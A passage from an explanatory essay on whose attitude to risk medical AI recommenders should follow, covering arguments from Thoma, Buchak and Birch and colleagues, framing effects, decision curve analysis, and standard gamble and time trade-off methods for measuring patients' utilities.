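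Defenders of deference have less reason to object to Buchak's principle than to the other standards, because she agrees with them whenever the patient's attitude to risk is known. They worry about how hard anyone will try to learn it. If a developer never asks, the cautious default applies to every patient. Thoma's deferential answer rules this out by requiring the chooser to first take reasonable steps to learn the patient's attitude.

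### One patient or ten thousand

A developer's control over how a system advises every patient raises what Thoma calls the *moral proxy problem*. If an AI system is not morally responsible for its own choices, we can think of it as choosing on some human's behalf, but it is often unclear whose. It might choose for the individual who would otherwise have made the decision, or for the designers and regulators who control all its decisions at once. Thoma argues that these two perspectives can call for different attitudes to risk.

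Her life-years example shows why. Suppose a system gives every patient the same treatment and their results are independent:

| Patients | Years lost under Treatment 1 (certain) | Average years lost under Treatment 2 (gamble) | Chance that Treatment 2 loses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 100 | 200 | 180 | about 30% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | about 11% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 18,000 | about 1 in 8,000 |

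As the number of patients grows, the chance of doing worse under Treatment 2 rises before it falls, and it is about the same for 1,000 patients as for one. But the possible shortfall is proportionally much smaller for the larger group. One unlucky patient loses nine times as many years under Treatment 2 as under Treatment 1, whereas for 1,000 patients there is only about a 1% chance that the total loss exceeds 2,200 years, a tenth more than under Treatment 1. Even the cautious risk function r(p) = p², which favoured Treatment 1 for a single patient, favours Treatment 2 when applied to the total for more than about 230 patients.

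These figures depend on the results being independent, as Thoma and Zhao both specify. A widely used AI system could break that condition by making the same mistake about everyone. If the true chance of the bad outcome were 12% instead of 10%, the expected loss from the gamble across 10,000 patients would be about 21,600 years, and with that many patients an overall loss would be nearly certain.

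Each patient faces the same risk under Treatment 2 whether the system advises one person or 10,000. Thoma contrasts this with coordination problems such as traffic, where everyone may benefit if all cars follow one rule. A cautious patient gets no such benefit from a risk-neutral system, which exposes them to a gamble they would have refused.

Thoma thinks either answer has a serious drawback. Allowing for individual caution almost certainly makes the total outcome worse, while imposing risk neutrality gives designers control of decisions that used to be dispersed. In a shorter essay, she observes that rules and regulations leave medical professionals some leeway, so nobody used to face the choice for all patients at once. She sees promise in an argument from liberal neutrality, the idea that authorities should not impose one view where reasonable people disagree, which favours the individual's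 perspective.

Zhao uses insurance to show how pooling reduces independent risks. A family that insures its house pays more on average than it gets back, and the insurer can take on the risk because it covers thousands of houses. A defender of deference can add that the insurer pays the family whose house burns down, but a health system that gambles for 10,000 patients cannot give 18 years back to those who lose them. The gamble saves about 2,000 life-years overall, but a cautious patient may reasonably ask why that is a reason for them to take it.

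### When everyone prefers the worse total

Mathematical results from social choice theory, the study of how to decide for groups, also count against deference. If we should defer to one person's risk attitude, then presumably, when every member of a group prefers one risky option to another, whoever chooses for the group should prefer it too. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites work by Blessenohl and others showing that this principle can conflict with choosing an option that is sure to turn out better overall.

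In a hypothetical case, ten cautious patients are offered two plans. Under plan A, each patient loses 2 years. Under plan B, one of the ten, picked by chance, loses 18 years and the rest lose nothing. All ten prefer A, because B gives each a 10% chance of losing 18 years. Yet the group is certain to lose 20 years in total under A and only 18 under B.

To answer the possible objection that B is not really better because it puts the whole loss on one person, Nissan-Rozen and Fiat consider options that are certain to be better in total and also more equal. Suppose two patients' remaining years depend on which of two equally likely strains of a virus they have both caught. Plan C gives a cautious patient 4 years either way, and gives a bold patient 10 years with the first strain and none with the second. Plan D gives both patients 7.5 years with the first strain and 2.5 with the second. The cautious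 patient may prefer C for the guaranteed 4 years, and the bold patient may prefer it for the chance of 10. But D gives more years in total with either strain (15 rather than 14 with the first, and 5 rather than 4 with the second) and shares them equally. Nissan-Rozen and Fiat argue that the only way to avoid such conflicts is to apply one attitude to risk to everyone, either risk-neutral or risk-averse.

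These results matter most when somebody has to choose one plan for a whole group, as in a vaccination campaign. In ordinary care, a cautious patient can choose the safe treatment and a bold patient the risky one. If their choices led to the same results as plan C, few people would say a doctor should have overruled them both. Nissan-Rozen and Fiat acknowledge that a duty to defer to patients' attitudes to risk could undermine their argument where those attitudes are known.

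### Who would set the standard

Someone would have to choose the standard, and the obvious candidates all have their own interests. An insurer saves money if the standard favours cheaper care, while a hospital that charges for each procedure earns more if the standard favours treatment. A public body has a budget to protect, although voters can at least hold it to account.

Clatterbuck and colleagues focus on developers, who must consider legal liability and their reputation as well as their moral duties to users. They cite the observation that people are more likely to win compensation for actual losses than for missed gains. Developers worried about lawsuits thus have reason to make a system cautious even where caution is bad for patients. The organisation that deploys a system may be liable too. When an Air Canada chatbot promised a customer a refund against company policy, a Canadian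 tribunal held the airline to that promise. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that developers' own risk attitudes should count for something, because developers share responsibility for what their systems do. That may be fair to developers, but patients bear the medical consequences of a system's recommendations.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of AI agent. A *proxy agent* represents its user and should copy the user's risk attitude. An *off-the-shelf tool* exists to produce good results, and its developer sets or limits its risk attitude. They count lawyers and personal assistants as representatives, but not doctors, which suggests that they would class most clinical recommenders as tools. An AI system that speaks for a patient is closer to a proxy, and applying one standard to every patient would defeat its purpose. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explores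 such a system for advance care planning and notes that human proxies under stress often reinterpret or override a patient's wishes.

Even a tool need not apply the same risk attitude to everyone. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare off-the-shelf AI to a menu of retirement portfolios, where experts offer a few levels of risk and publish each one's past performance. In one set of hypothetical results for 1970–2014, a conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, while an aggressive one returned 10% with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A developer could offer cautious, neutral and bold versions of a recommender and publish the results of each. Patients could then choose their level of risk within limits the developer considers reasonable. Those who didn't choose would still get the developer's default.

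## The view that the machine should report probabilities and leave the weighing to people

A developer who offers cautious, neutral and bold versions of a recommender still has to decide what each version recommends. The developer could avoid this by having the software report only a probability, leaving the doctor and patient to decide what to do. Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel, Abhinav Jha and Anya Plutynski, three philosophers and a biomedical engineer, argued for something close to this in *Nature Medicine* in 2022.

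### The case against a built-in cut-off

Many diagnostic AI systems are probabilistic classifiers, which turn a scan into a probability, such as the chance that a mammogram shows cancer. A radiologist in a screening programme has to decide whether to call a woman back for more tests, typically a biopsy. Software that does the radiologist's job needs a cut-off to turn its probability into that decision. A lower cut-off means that the software misses fewer cancers but more healthy women have biopsies. Birch and colleagues argue that no single cut-off suits everyone, because patients differ in whether they would rather risk an unnecessary biopsy or a missed cancer. A programmer who builds in a cut-off makes that choice for all of them.

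*Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), a Stanford HAI article about this argument, gives the example of a suspicious spot on a scan. The software recommends follow-up if the probability of cancer is above 80%, and the doctor sees the recommendation but not the probability or the cut-off. The doctor therefore couldn't tell a spot with a 79% probability from one with a 2% probability. By the threshold formula, an 80% cut-off implies that a needless follow-up is four times as bad as a missed cancer. The figure is only an illustration, but few patients would accept that ratio if the follow-up were a biopsy, and the doctor can't object to a cut-off they can't see.

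Birch and colleagues propose two remedies. In the first, the software reports the probability, and a doctor who knows the patient's values makes the recommendation. In the second, the patient fills in a short questionnaire, much as investors do for a financial adviser, and the software adjusts its cut-off to the answers. The questions would cover false alarms, missed disease, over-treatment and how much the patient values extra years of life in different states of health. In one sample question, the patient chooses between risking complications from surgery on a benign tumour and risking missing a cancerous one. In Stanford HAI's example, a patient averse to treatment might get a cut-off of 90%, while one who most fears a missed cancer might get one below 80%. Only the second patient would then get follow-up for a spot at 85%.

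Stanford HAI describes the adjusted cut-off as leaving the doctor out, but Birch and colleagues' preferred version has a doctor who also reads the scan and can overturn the recommendation. They worry that patients would not trust a system without a doctor. They cite a Dutch study in which the public did not support AI reading mammograms without a radiologist, and they found similar resistance in their own survey of American patient-advocacy groups. Most respondents also disliked the idea that a doctor or an algorithm might hide uncertainty about their scan, or handle that uncertainty without considering their preferences.

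The questionnaire's proponents acknowledge that it has problems. Its wording could influence the answers, and many patients have never heard of over-diagnosis, the discovery of a disease that would never have troubled them. Patients also need a way to override their own profile, since someone who usually dreads false alarms may care more about a missed cancer this time. Other patients will have no view or will prefer not to give one. Birch and colleagues accept that the software needs a sensible default cut-off for these patients, which means somebody else still has to do the weighing for them.

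### When the clinician does the weighing

A doctor who receives a probability but knows nothing about the patient's preferences has little to go on except the doctor's own. Birch and colleagues consider this arrangement for breast screening and raise nearly the same objection to it as to the fixed cut-off, that it ignores the patient's values. Their first remedy therefore combines reporting probabilities with finding out what the patient wants.

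There may be a case for letting doctors be more cautious than their patients. Bovens (2014), in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, argues that people who gamble with their own welfare and lose can take responsibility for the result, but good people find it harder to get over a loss they caused someone else. He concludes that it is permissible, though not obligatory, to choose more conservatively for others than those people would choose for themselves, even when they are rational and fully informed. His example is a social planner who cannot let a bad outcome happen "on my watch".

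Bovens, in *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, applies the argument to childbirth. He cites Johnson and Rehavi's finding that unplanned caesareans are less common among mothers who are doctors than among other mothers. A vaginal birth can go very well or very badly, while the outcome of a caesarean usually falls in between. Bovens suggests that obstetricians see themselves as carrying out the mother's own decision when she is a doctor, but feel that they are deciding on her behalf when she is not, and so are more cautious.

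In his model, continuing with labour has a two-thirds chance of the best outcome, with a utility of 1, and a one-third chance of the worst, with a utility of 0. The caesarean is worth slightly less than 2/3 to the mother, so she would narrowly refuse it, while a slightly more cautious obstetrician would perform it. How far this permission extends depends on how much extra caution is reasonable. At a middling setting of Bovens's formula for caution, continuing with labour is worth (2/3 × √1 + 1/3 × √0)², or about 0.44. The obstetrician would then favour a caesarean that the mother rated as low as 0.45, even though she would clearly prefer to continue with labour at that rating.

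Obstetricians also earn more for caesareans, and Bovens concedes that the difference between the two groups of mothers disappears in hospitals that pay them a fixed salary. That suggests the difference is due more to money than to conscience. The example shows what his argument would permit, but it is weak evidence that doctors reason this way.

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma raises a deeper problem. Counting a doctor's distress among the outcomes would be the natural way to allow for it, but then the doctor would no longer be choosing purely for the patient. So Bovens must mean that the decision-maker is entitled to choose the risk attitude. Thoma asks why, in that case, the decision-maker may only be more cautious than the patient, and not bolder. A bold doctor could say that no patient should lose their one chance of a minimally decent life on that doctor's watch.

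Bovens could reply that people feel worse about harming others than they feel good about helping them, which some psychologists use to explain caution on other people's behalf. But a patient who misses a cure has also been harmed under the doctor's care. Bovens's argument seems weakest when the patient can choose. If people can accept losses from their own gambles, a doctor who dreads being responsible for a bad result has a good reason to explain the probabilities and let the patient decide.

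Knowing what a patient would choose may not be enough either. The meta-analysis Thoma cites on choosing for others also found that people's predictions of what someone else would choose had little relation to what they chose for that person. A doctor could read a patient's questionnaire, predict the patient's choice correctly and still recommend something else.

### The same numbers in different words

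Suppose the patient does the weighing. The software, or the doctor who passes on its output, still has to put the probability into words. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker and colleagues asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some of them read how many people would live and others how many would die:

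| Out of 100 people | Surgery | Radiation therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment, after one year, after five years | 90, 68, 34 | 100, 77, 22 |
| Dead after treatment, after one year, after five years | 10, 32, 66 | 0, 23, 78 |

The two rows contain the same information. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18% of the 247 people who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality figures. They suggest that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% feels like a bigger advantage than raising survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients, so having a doctor read the number first does not protect against it. More people also chose surgery when the treatments were named, and when they saw life expectancies instead of cumulative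 probabilities.

Showing both wordings can still influence people's choices. In a later experiment, *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only mortality, as were those who saw only survival. The result doesn't show whether adding the survival figures brought people's choices closer to what they wanted. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people would choose consistently if they converted every description into one standard form. A developer could convert the descriptions for them, but would have to pick the form, and the gap between 18% and 44% shows how much that could affect their choices.

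People can also make mistakes when they combine several probabilities themselves. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people, 73%, took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and is therefore better whether they win or lose. When people saw the combined figures, they always chose the better pair. A patient who receives separate probabilities for two related treatments could make a similar mistake, which software could prevent by combining the probabilities for them.

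Some critics doubt that responding to wording is a mistake. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* rejects the idea that rational people must treat logically equivalent descriptions alike. One reason to agree is that listeners learn from a speaker's choice of words. A patient whose doctor talks about deaths may reasonably infer that the doctor is worried. If so, patients are less irrational than the experiments suggest, but bare numbers are no more neutral, because patients may read a recommendation into the wording even when nobody intended one.

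Defaults have a similar effect, since people often stay with whatever happens if they do nothing. Countries that presume consent to organ donation unless people opt out, for example, have far more people counted as willing donors than countries that ask people to opt in. A system that only reports probabilities also sets a default. In breast screening, that default is no follow-up, because the woman has no biopsy unless somebody acts on the number.

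### Choices behind the number

Developers also make value judgements before there is a probability to report. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a much simpler tool than a diagnostic AI, the equation doctors use to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. The equation relies on creatinine, a waste product in the blood, because measuring filtration directly is laborious. Doctors use the estimate to diagnose kidney disease, adjust drug doses and decide who can receive or donate a kidney.

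Most of the people in the original data were Black or White, and nobody knew how well the equation would work for many other groups. Its developers chose to aim for accuracy against the measured rate, decided how to measure accuracy and how much was enough, and chose the inputs. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting for age, sex and whether the patient was Black. The race adjustment made the equation more accurate by the developers' measure, but it raised the estimate for Black patients, which could make them look too healthy for a transplant. In 2020 major hospitals began to challenge the adjustment, partly because it could delay transplants and partly because it treated race as biology. A national task force later recommended an equation without race, as a balance between performance and fairness.

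Two people with the same creatinine level, age and sex could thus get different estimates before any doctor applied a cut-off. Showing the raw estimate would not have revealed the dispute. A single figure can also look more certain than it is. Birch and colleagues suggest that a system trained on a small or unrepresentative set of patients should report a range of probabilities. A range would show the uncertainty better, but it can make the decision harder. A patient who wants a biopsy above 25% knows what to do with an estimate of 30%, but not with a range of 20% to 45%.

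### Comparing models without fixing a cut-off

A hospital that wants to leave the cut-off to patients still has to choose which model to buy. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, compares models over a range of cut-offs. Yu and colleagues describe it as a way to evaluate predictions without explicitly asking anyone for utilities, and *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for evaluating AI in heart imaging, recognises it as an established method that also works for AI. At each cut-off, the analyst calculates

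Net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × cut-off / (1 − cut-off)

where n is the number of people tested. The last fraction is the weighing that each cut-off implies: 19 needless biopsies cancel out one cancer found at 5%, and four do at 20%.

Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 have cancer, and a hospital is comparing two models:

| Cut-off | People flagged by model A | People flagged by model B | Net benefit per 1,000: A | Net benefit per 1,000: B | Net benefit per 1,000: biopsy everyone |
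|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 with cancer, 400 without | 85 with cancer, 250 without | 74 | 72 | 53 |
| 20% | 80 with cancer, 200 without | 70 with cancer, 100 without | 30 | 45 | −125 |

Model A is slightly better for patients who would want a biopsy at a 5% risk, and model B is clearly better for those who would wait until 20%. Because neither model is better at every cut-off a reasonable patient might choose, the hospital can't choose between them without knowing patients' preferences. If it buys only one, it will serve some patients better than others, even if the software never recommends anything. The analyst also has to decide which cut-offs are reasonable enough to include.

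### Advice in free text

Birch and colleagues' remedies suit software that outputs one probability for one defined event. A language model calculates probabilities of the next piece of text, not of a disease. When it answers a question about growth hormone for a short 14-year-old, its answer includes some outcomes, omits others, and presents them in a particular order and tone. Calling two extra centimetres "a modest gain" is partly a judgement of their worth. The answer has no cut-off that a developer could display or a patient could adjust. A user can ask for a probability, but the model generates that number as text too, and someone would have to check separately whether such numbers match patients' outcomes.

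Values enter these models at several stages of training. Yu and colleagues explain that developers choose the text a model first learns from, then pay people to write example answers and rank the model's own. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, about 40 contractors did this work. Users can then change the weighing through their instructions. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the growth hormone case three times with the same medical facts, instructing it to answer once as the doctor, once as the insurance company and once as the boy's parents.

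A patient also cannot get a neutral reading of a classifier's output by pasting it into a chatbot. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both since superseded, medical cases designed to reveal ten human biases. In a case about choosing a treatment for lung cancer, the models favoured surgery more often when the statistics described survival than when they described deaths, as people had done four decades earlier.

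## Can a patient's risk attitude be measured?

A recommender can follow a patient's risk attitude only if someone measures it. Decision analysts have interviewed people about their health preferences since the 1970s, mostly to calculate QALYs, and the standard gamble and the time trade-off are still among their main tools. Only the standard gamble involves risk, so a patient's answers to the two may differ because of risk attitude. But the difference has other possible explanations, so comparing the answers does not reliably separate risk attitude from outcome weights. Different explanations can lead to opposite advice about the same operation.

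### Two interviews with one patient

In a standard gamble, an interviewer might ask a woman with severe arthritis who expects to live ten more years whether she would rather spend those years with arthritis or take a hypothetical treatment. The treatment would give her ten years of full health with probability p and otherwise kill her.

The interviewer then varies p. She takes the treatment at a 99% chance of full health and keeps the arthritis at 50%. She accepts at 95% and refuses at 70%, then accepts at 90% and refuses at 80%. She cannot decide at 85%. van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, used this "ping-pong" search because it produces fewer inconsistencies than asking people directly for the probability at which they are undecided.

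Full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. If she finds the two options equally good, then

Utility of life with arthritis = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so her utility is 0.85.

The time trade-off removes the risk. The interviewer now asks whether she would rather live ten years with arthritis or a shorter time in full health. She would take nine healthy years but not four, and eight but not six. At seven she cannot decide. The usual formula is

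Utility of life with arthritis = years in full health / years with arthritis

which gives 7/10, or 0.70.

Now a surgeon offers her a real operation, with an 80% chance of curing the arthritis and a 20% chance of killing her. Its expected utility is 0.80, so she should have it if living with arthritis has a utility of 0.70, as the time trade-off found, but refuse it if the utility is 0.85, as the standard gamble found. Studies regularly find, as in her case, that the standard gamble gives higher utilities than the time trade-off for the same state of health.

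### Why the answers differ

The traditional explanation is that the time trade-off formula wrongly assumes every year of life is worth the same. Many people value the next few years more than later ones, so their utility for life-years rises steeply at first and then more slowly. If this patient's utility for T healthy years is √T, the seven healthy years she would accept are worth √7/√10 of the full ten, or 0.84. That is almost the same as her standard gamble answer, and it changes the recommendation from having the operation to not having it.

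Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard gamble utilities*, argued that this account is incomplete. The account assumes people choose between gambles by expected utility, and there is plenty of evidence that they don't. Bleichrodt worked out how three known departures from expected utility would affect the two interviews.

One is probability weighting. People tend to treat small probabilities as if they were larger and large ones as if they were smaller, with the change at about 0.35. Tversky and Kahneman described the pattern with the formula

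w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. If γ were 1, people would take probabilities at face value. With 0.61, an 85% chance has a weight of only about 0.65. On this account, the patient held out for an 85% chance of full health because it counted for only 65% in her mind, and her true utility for life with arthritis is 0.65. The time trade-off has no probabilities in it, so weighting does not affect it.

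Another is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. In the standard gamble, the patient probably takes life with arthritis as her starting point, since it is the option that stays fixed. Full health is then a gain and death is a loss. If U is her utility for life with arthritis, she is indifferent when

w(0.85) × (1 − U) = λ × w(0.15) × U

where λ is how much more heavily losses count. With Tversky and Kahneman's value of 2.25 for λ, and their slightly different γ of 0.69 for losses, U comes to about 0.57.

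Loss aversion also raises time trade-off answers, because the patient has to give up years to gain health. Bleichrodt notes that reversing the question should reverse the effect. If the interviewer asked how many years with arthritis would be as good as seven healthy years, the patient would be giving up health to gain years, and loss aversion would make her utility look too low.

The last departure is scale compatibility, which means people pay more attention to whatever they adjust in their answer. In the time trade-off they adjust years, so years count for more and they give up fewer of them. In the standard gamble they adjust a probability, but they might concentrate on the chance of cure or on the chance of death, so the effect could bias the result in either direction.

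Bleichrodt concludes that standard gamble utilities are generally too high, while time trade-off utilities have errors in both directions. If those errors roughly cancel, the time trade-off could be the better guide despite its crude formula, and several studies had found that it matched people's preferences better. Correcting the time trade-off only for how people value later years would then be a mistake, because it would remove the one error that lowers the utility. The patient's 0.84 might therefore be less accurate than her 0.70.

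### Corrections in practice

van Osch and colleagues tested this idea on 45 healthy people, who valued six states of arthritis by both methods. The researchers dropped two people from the analysis. One had grandparents of 90 and thought the life expectancy on offer was far too short, and the other said that God would decide. Among the rest, the correction for how people value later years made almost no difference on average. If that downward error is negligible, it cannot cancel the upward ones, so van Osch and colleagues suspect that time trade-off utilities are too high as well. The standard gamble came closest to the time trade-off when they corrected it as though people saw every outcome as a gain. But agreement between two methods is weak evidence if both are too high.

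Other people do value later years less. In *Utility Assessment in Cancer Patients* (1994), Stiggelbout, Kiebert and colleagues interviewed 30 men who had been free of testicular cancer for at least two years. They asked how many years of good health for certain would be as good as an even chance of ten healthy years or immediate death. The average answer was 3.7 years. Each man's answers to this and two similar questions gave an exponent r, where the utility of T years is T^r. An r of 1 means that all years count equally, and an r of 0.5 is the square root. The average r was 0.74, but individual men ranged from 0.30 to 1.78.

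For the arthritis patient, the average exponent changes 0.70 to 0.77, which still favours the operation. The lowest exponent gives 0.90 and the highest gives 0.53, so an average correction is little help in deciding what one patient should do.

The correction also reintroduces risk into a method meant to exclude it. A man who accepts 3.7 certain years instead of a 50% chance of ten may value the early years most, or he may dislike gambling with his life. Stiggelbout and colleagues could not separate these explanations but suspected that the dislike of gambling mattered more. One man who had given up years of life in the time trade-off refused even a 1% risk of death in the standard gamble.

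Lipman and colleagues, whose corrections closed the gap between the two methods, measured each person's probability weighting, loss aversion and valuation of life-years separately. This took each of their 97 participants, all students, about 55 minutes at a computer. When the researchers summarised the same answers with standard formulas, including Tversky and Kahneman's, a gap remained. The students' median γ for gains was 0.92, compared with Tversky and Kahneman's 0.61, and 42% of the students had a γ above 1, which departs from the usual pattern. With a γ of 0.92, the arthritis patient's 0.85 falls only to 0.83, and the recommendation is again to refuse the operation.

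| How an analyst reads her answers | Utility of life with arthritis | Operation with an expected utility of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off, as answered | 0.70 | Have it |
| Time trade-off, average exponent of the testicular cancer patients | 0.77 | Have it |
| Time trade-off, square root | 0.84 | Refuse it |
| Standard gamble, as answered | 0.85 | Refuse it |
| Standard gamble, students' median weighting | 0.83 | Refuse it |
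| Standard gamble, Tversky and Kahneman's weighting | 0.65 | Have it |
| Standard gamble, their weighting and loss aversion | 0.57 | Have it |

There is also reason to doubt the fully corrected figures. For a state with slight problems in walking and in usual activities, Lipman and colleagues' corrected utilities averaged about 0.5, whereas the Dutch national figure is 0.876. Taken literally, a utility of 0.5 means that someone should accept an even chance of death to get rid of those slight problems. In the standard gamble, the students had asked for much better odds, with an average answer of 0.75. Lipman and colleagues say that the low values call for more research, and 29 of the students had rated at least one state below another that was plainly no better. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, later applied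 individual corrections to the answers of 150 members of the public, whom they interviewed online.

### Error or attitude

Correcting the standard gamble assumes that probability weighting and loss aversion are errors. Bleichrodt defends this because expected utility is still the leading theory of how people *should* choose, so advice should not copy people's departures from it. But anyone who thinks, as Makins does, that doctors should respect patients' risk attitudes has a reason to object, because the bias that economists want to remove can be mathematically identical to such an attitude. In Buchak's theory, the risk function r enters the formula in the same way as w. A gamble with probability p of full health and otherwise death is worth r(p), so a patient who is indifferent at 85% has a utility for arthritis of r(0.85).

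They lead to different advice. Suppose an analyst corrects the patient's 0.85 to 0.65 and compares it with the operation's expected utility of 0.80. The analyst will recommend surgery, even though the operation offers an 80% chance of full health, which the patient turned down in the interview. If the analyst also applies her weighting to the operation, an 80% chance is worth about 0.61 to her, less than the 0.65 for arthritis, and the advice agrees with her refusal. The same happens with any function that gives more weight to 85% than to 80%.

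Whether it would be right to override her depends on why she refused. She may have misjudged what 80% means, in which case she might change her mind if shown a picture of 100 patients with 80 of them cured. Or she may have understood the figure and not wanted to run a one-in-five risk of death. She would answer 85% in either case, so the interviewer has to ask about her reasons. Under Makins's refinement, the interviewer would also ask whether she approves of her own caution.

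In Tversky and Kahneman's curve, a person's caution varies with the odds. The curve gives a 5% chance a weight of about 13%, so someone who is wary of an operation that usually works may be keen on a drug that rarely does. Labelling that person "cautious" would be wrong for the decision about the drug.

The two interviews together do not settle the patient's risk attitude either. If 0.70 is her true utility for life with arthritis, then r(0.85) = 0.70, which corresponds to a risk function of about p^2.2 and means she is very cautious. If she instead cares more about the near future and values years by their square root, her true utility is 0.84 and her risk function is about p^1.1, which is close to risk-neutral.

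### Lung cancer and immediate death

Despite these problems, measured preferences can show that a standard recommendation is wrong for some patients. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed people with operable lung cancer, who could have surgery or radiation. Surgery seemed to offer a better chance of surviving five years and a longer average life, but patients could die from the operation. A doctor who looked only at five-year survival would have chosen surgery for every patient.

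McNeil and colleagues used the same kind of even-chance gambles that Stiggelbout and colleagues later gave to their patients. Under expected utility, someone who would accept 2.5 certain years in place of an even chance of ten years or immediate death values the first 2.5 years as much as the other 7.5 together. Surgery puts those early years at risk, and radiation mostly protects them. McNeil and colleagues found that the patients were very reluctant to risk immediate death. When they combined these attitudes with the survival figures, radiation came out as the better treatment for several patients.

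That conclusion holds without separating risk attitude from the value of early years, because both favour radiation. But the gambles must have measured something real. Bursztajn, a psychiatrist, and Hamm, a psychologist, doubted this in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* (1982). They suspected people would look less cautious if the bad outcome were death in a week instead of immediate death. A patient with a moral rule against suicide might refuse any gamble with an even chance of dying at once, and so look more risk-averse than under another method. Other patients might think a quick death under anaesthetic is a good way to die, which is hard to express when the questions are only about how many years they have left. Fear soon after a diagnosis could push the answers in either direction.

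Bursztajn and Hamm recommended something more like a good psychiatric interview, in which a patient feels secure enough to say what matters. They also wanted researchers to compare the formal methods with a clinician's intuition. This seems fair, although nobody can check which risk attitude went into the intuition. Meanwhile, McNeil and colleagues had changed their own method. In a later study of cancer of the larynx, they offered gambles between a full life expectancy and death within a few months.

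Older patients with lung cancer still face a similar choice. *Comparison of surgical and radiotherapy outcomes in octogenarians* found that, for the first seven months, American patients who had surgery for early-stage disease did worse than those who had radiation, because more of them died around the time of the operation. After that they did better, and their median survival was 67 months, compared with 33 for radiation patients. Doctors tend to operate on fitter patients, so surgery probably accounts for only part of that difference.

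Not all people with lung cancer are cautious. *Incorporating risk preferences of patients in the valuation of immune checkpoint inhibitors*, a review of drugs that help the immune system attack tumours, reports that some patients will take a risk for a small chance of long survival or a cure. This does not necessarily contradict the 1978 findings, because a patient with an operable tumour has several good years to lose, while one with advanced disease may have very few.

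### The standard gamble in a clinic

Most of these interviews took place in research studies, with people who had time to practise. A trial in Newcastle upon Tyne, England, tried the standard gamble on patients who had a real decision to make. They were over 60, had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely, and were considering the blood thinner warfarin. ISRCTN's *Decision Analysis in Routine Treatment II* (2002) records that the trial, DARTS II, began with three groups. One used an "explicit" computer tool, which included a standard gamble to find out the patient's values. Another used a shorter "implicit" version, and a control group had paper guidelines.

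Researchers watched the sessions and interviewed 30 participants. According to *Qualitative methods in a randomised controlled trial*, the standard gamble confused people and was unlikely to produce valid data on their values. The team stopped the explicit arm in October 2003 and continued the other two.

The evidence from DARTS II is limited to one version of the standard gamble in one group of patients, but a recommender would have to advise patients like these. Some younger patients also had difficulty. Of Stiggelbout and colleagues' 30 men, whose average age was 31, four could not answer the life-year gambles and one could not answer any of the time trade-off questions. Three more misunderstood the time trade-off, including one who said that years of life including chemotherapy were worth no healthy time. Software that recorded only his number would have registered a preference for dying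 sooner over having chemotherapy.

### Choosing between whole treatments

In a discrete choice experiment, respondents repeatedly choose between two or more hypothetical treatments that differ in several features at once, so they don't have to state a point of indifference. de Bekker-Grob, Niers and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’ Preferences for Surgical Management of Esophageal Cancer*, asked 104 people who had had surgery for cancer of the gullet to choose between operations that differed in the risk of dying in hospital, the risk of lasting symptoms, the chance of being alive in five years, the risk of complications, and how many such operations the hospital performed.

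The analyst then estimates how much each feature contributed to the choices. In a simple model, the value of a treatment is

V = a × (chance of five-year survival) − b × (risk of death in hospital) + …

and people are more likely to choose a treatment the higher its V is compared with the alternative. If each percentage point of survival adds 0.05 to V and each point of hospital risk subtracts 0.10, then a gain of 10 points in survival is worth 0.5. An extra 5 points of hospital risk would cancel it out, so the maximum acceptable risk for that gain is 5 percentage points. This tells a doctor something directly useful without a detour through death in a hypothetical gamble.

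A formula like this still mixes risk attitude with outcome weights, since b covers both. An increase in risk from 1% to 2% also counts as much as one from 20% to 21%, whereas under probability weighting the two count differently. An analyst can add a curve to weight the probabilities, but needs more data to estimate it.

In *Balancing benefits and risks in lung cancer therapies*, more than half the patients always picked the treatment with the best chance of survival, whatever its side effects. They may have valued survival above everything else on offer, or they may have simplified a difficult task by looking at only one feature. For these patients, the experiment can show that the acceptable risk was higher than any it presented, but not how high. Preferences also varied with age, education, health literacy and how far people felt in control of their health. If people with low health literacy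 chose differently because they found the probabilities hard to follow, a recommender that copied their choices would reproduce their misunderstanding.

The main weakness of these experiments for deference is that they usually describe groups. De Bekker-Grob and colleagues found that lasting symptoms and five-year survival mattered most on average, but that preferences varied between patients. Yu and colleagues warn that applying a group's utilities to an individual raises a problem of autonomy, since that person's utilities may differ. A discrete choice experiment could supply a well-founded default for patients who have not stated a preference. A recommender could replace that default with a patient's own preferences only if that patient answered enough questions.

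### Questionnaires and repeat answers

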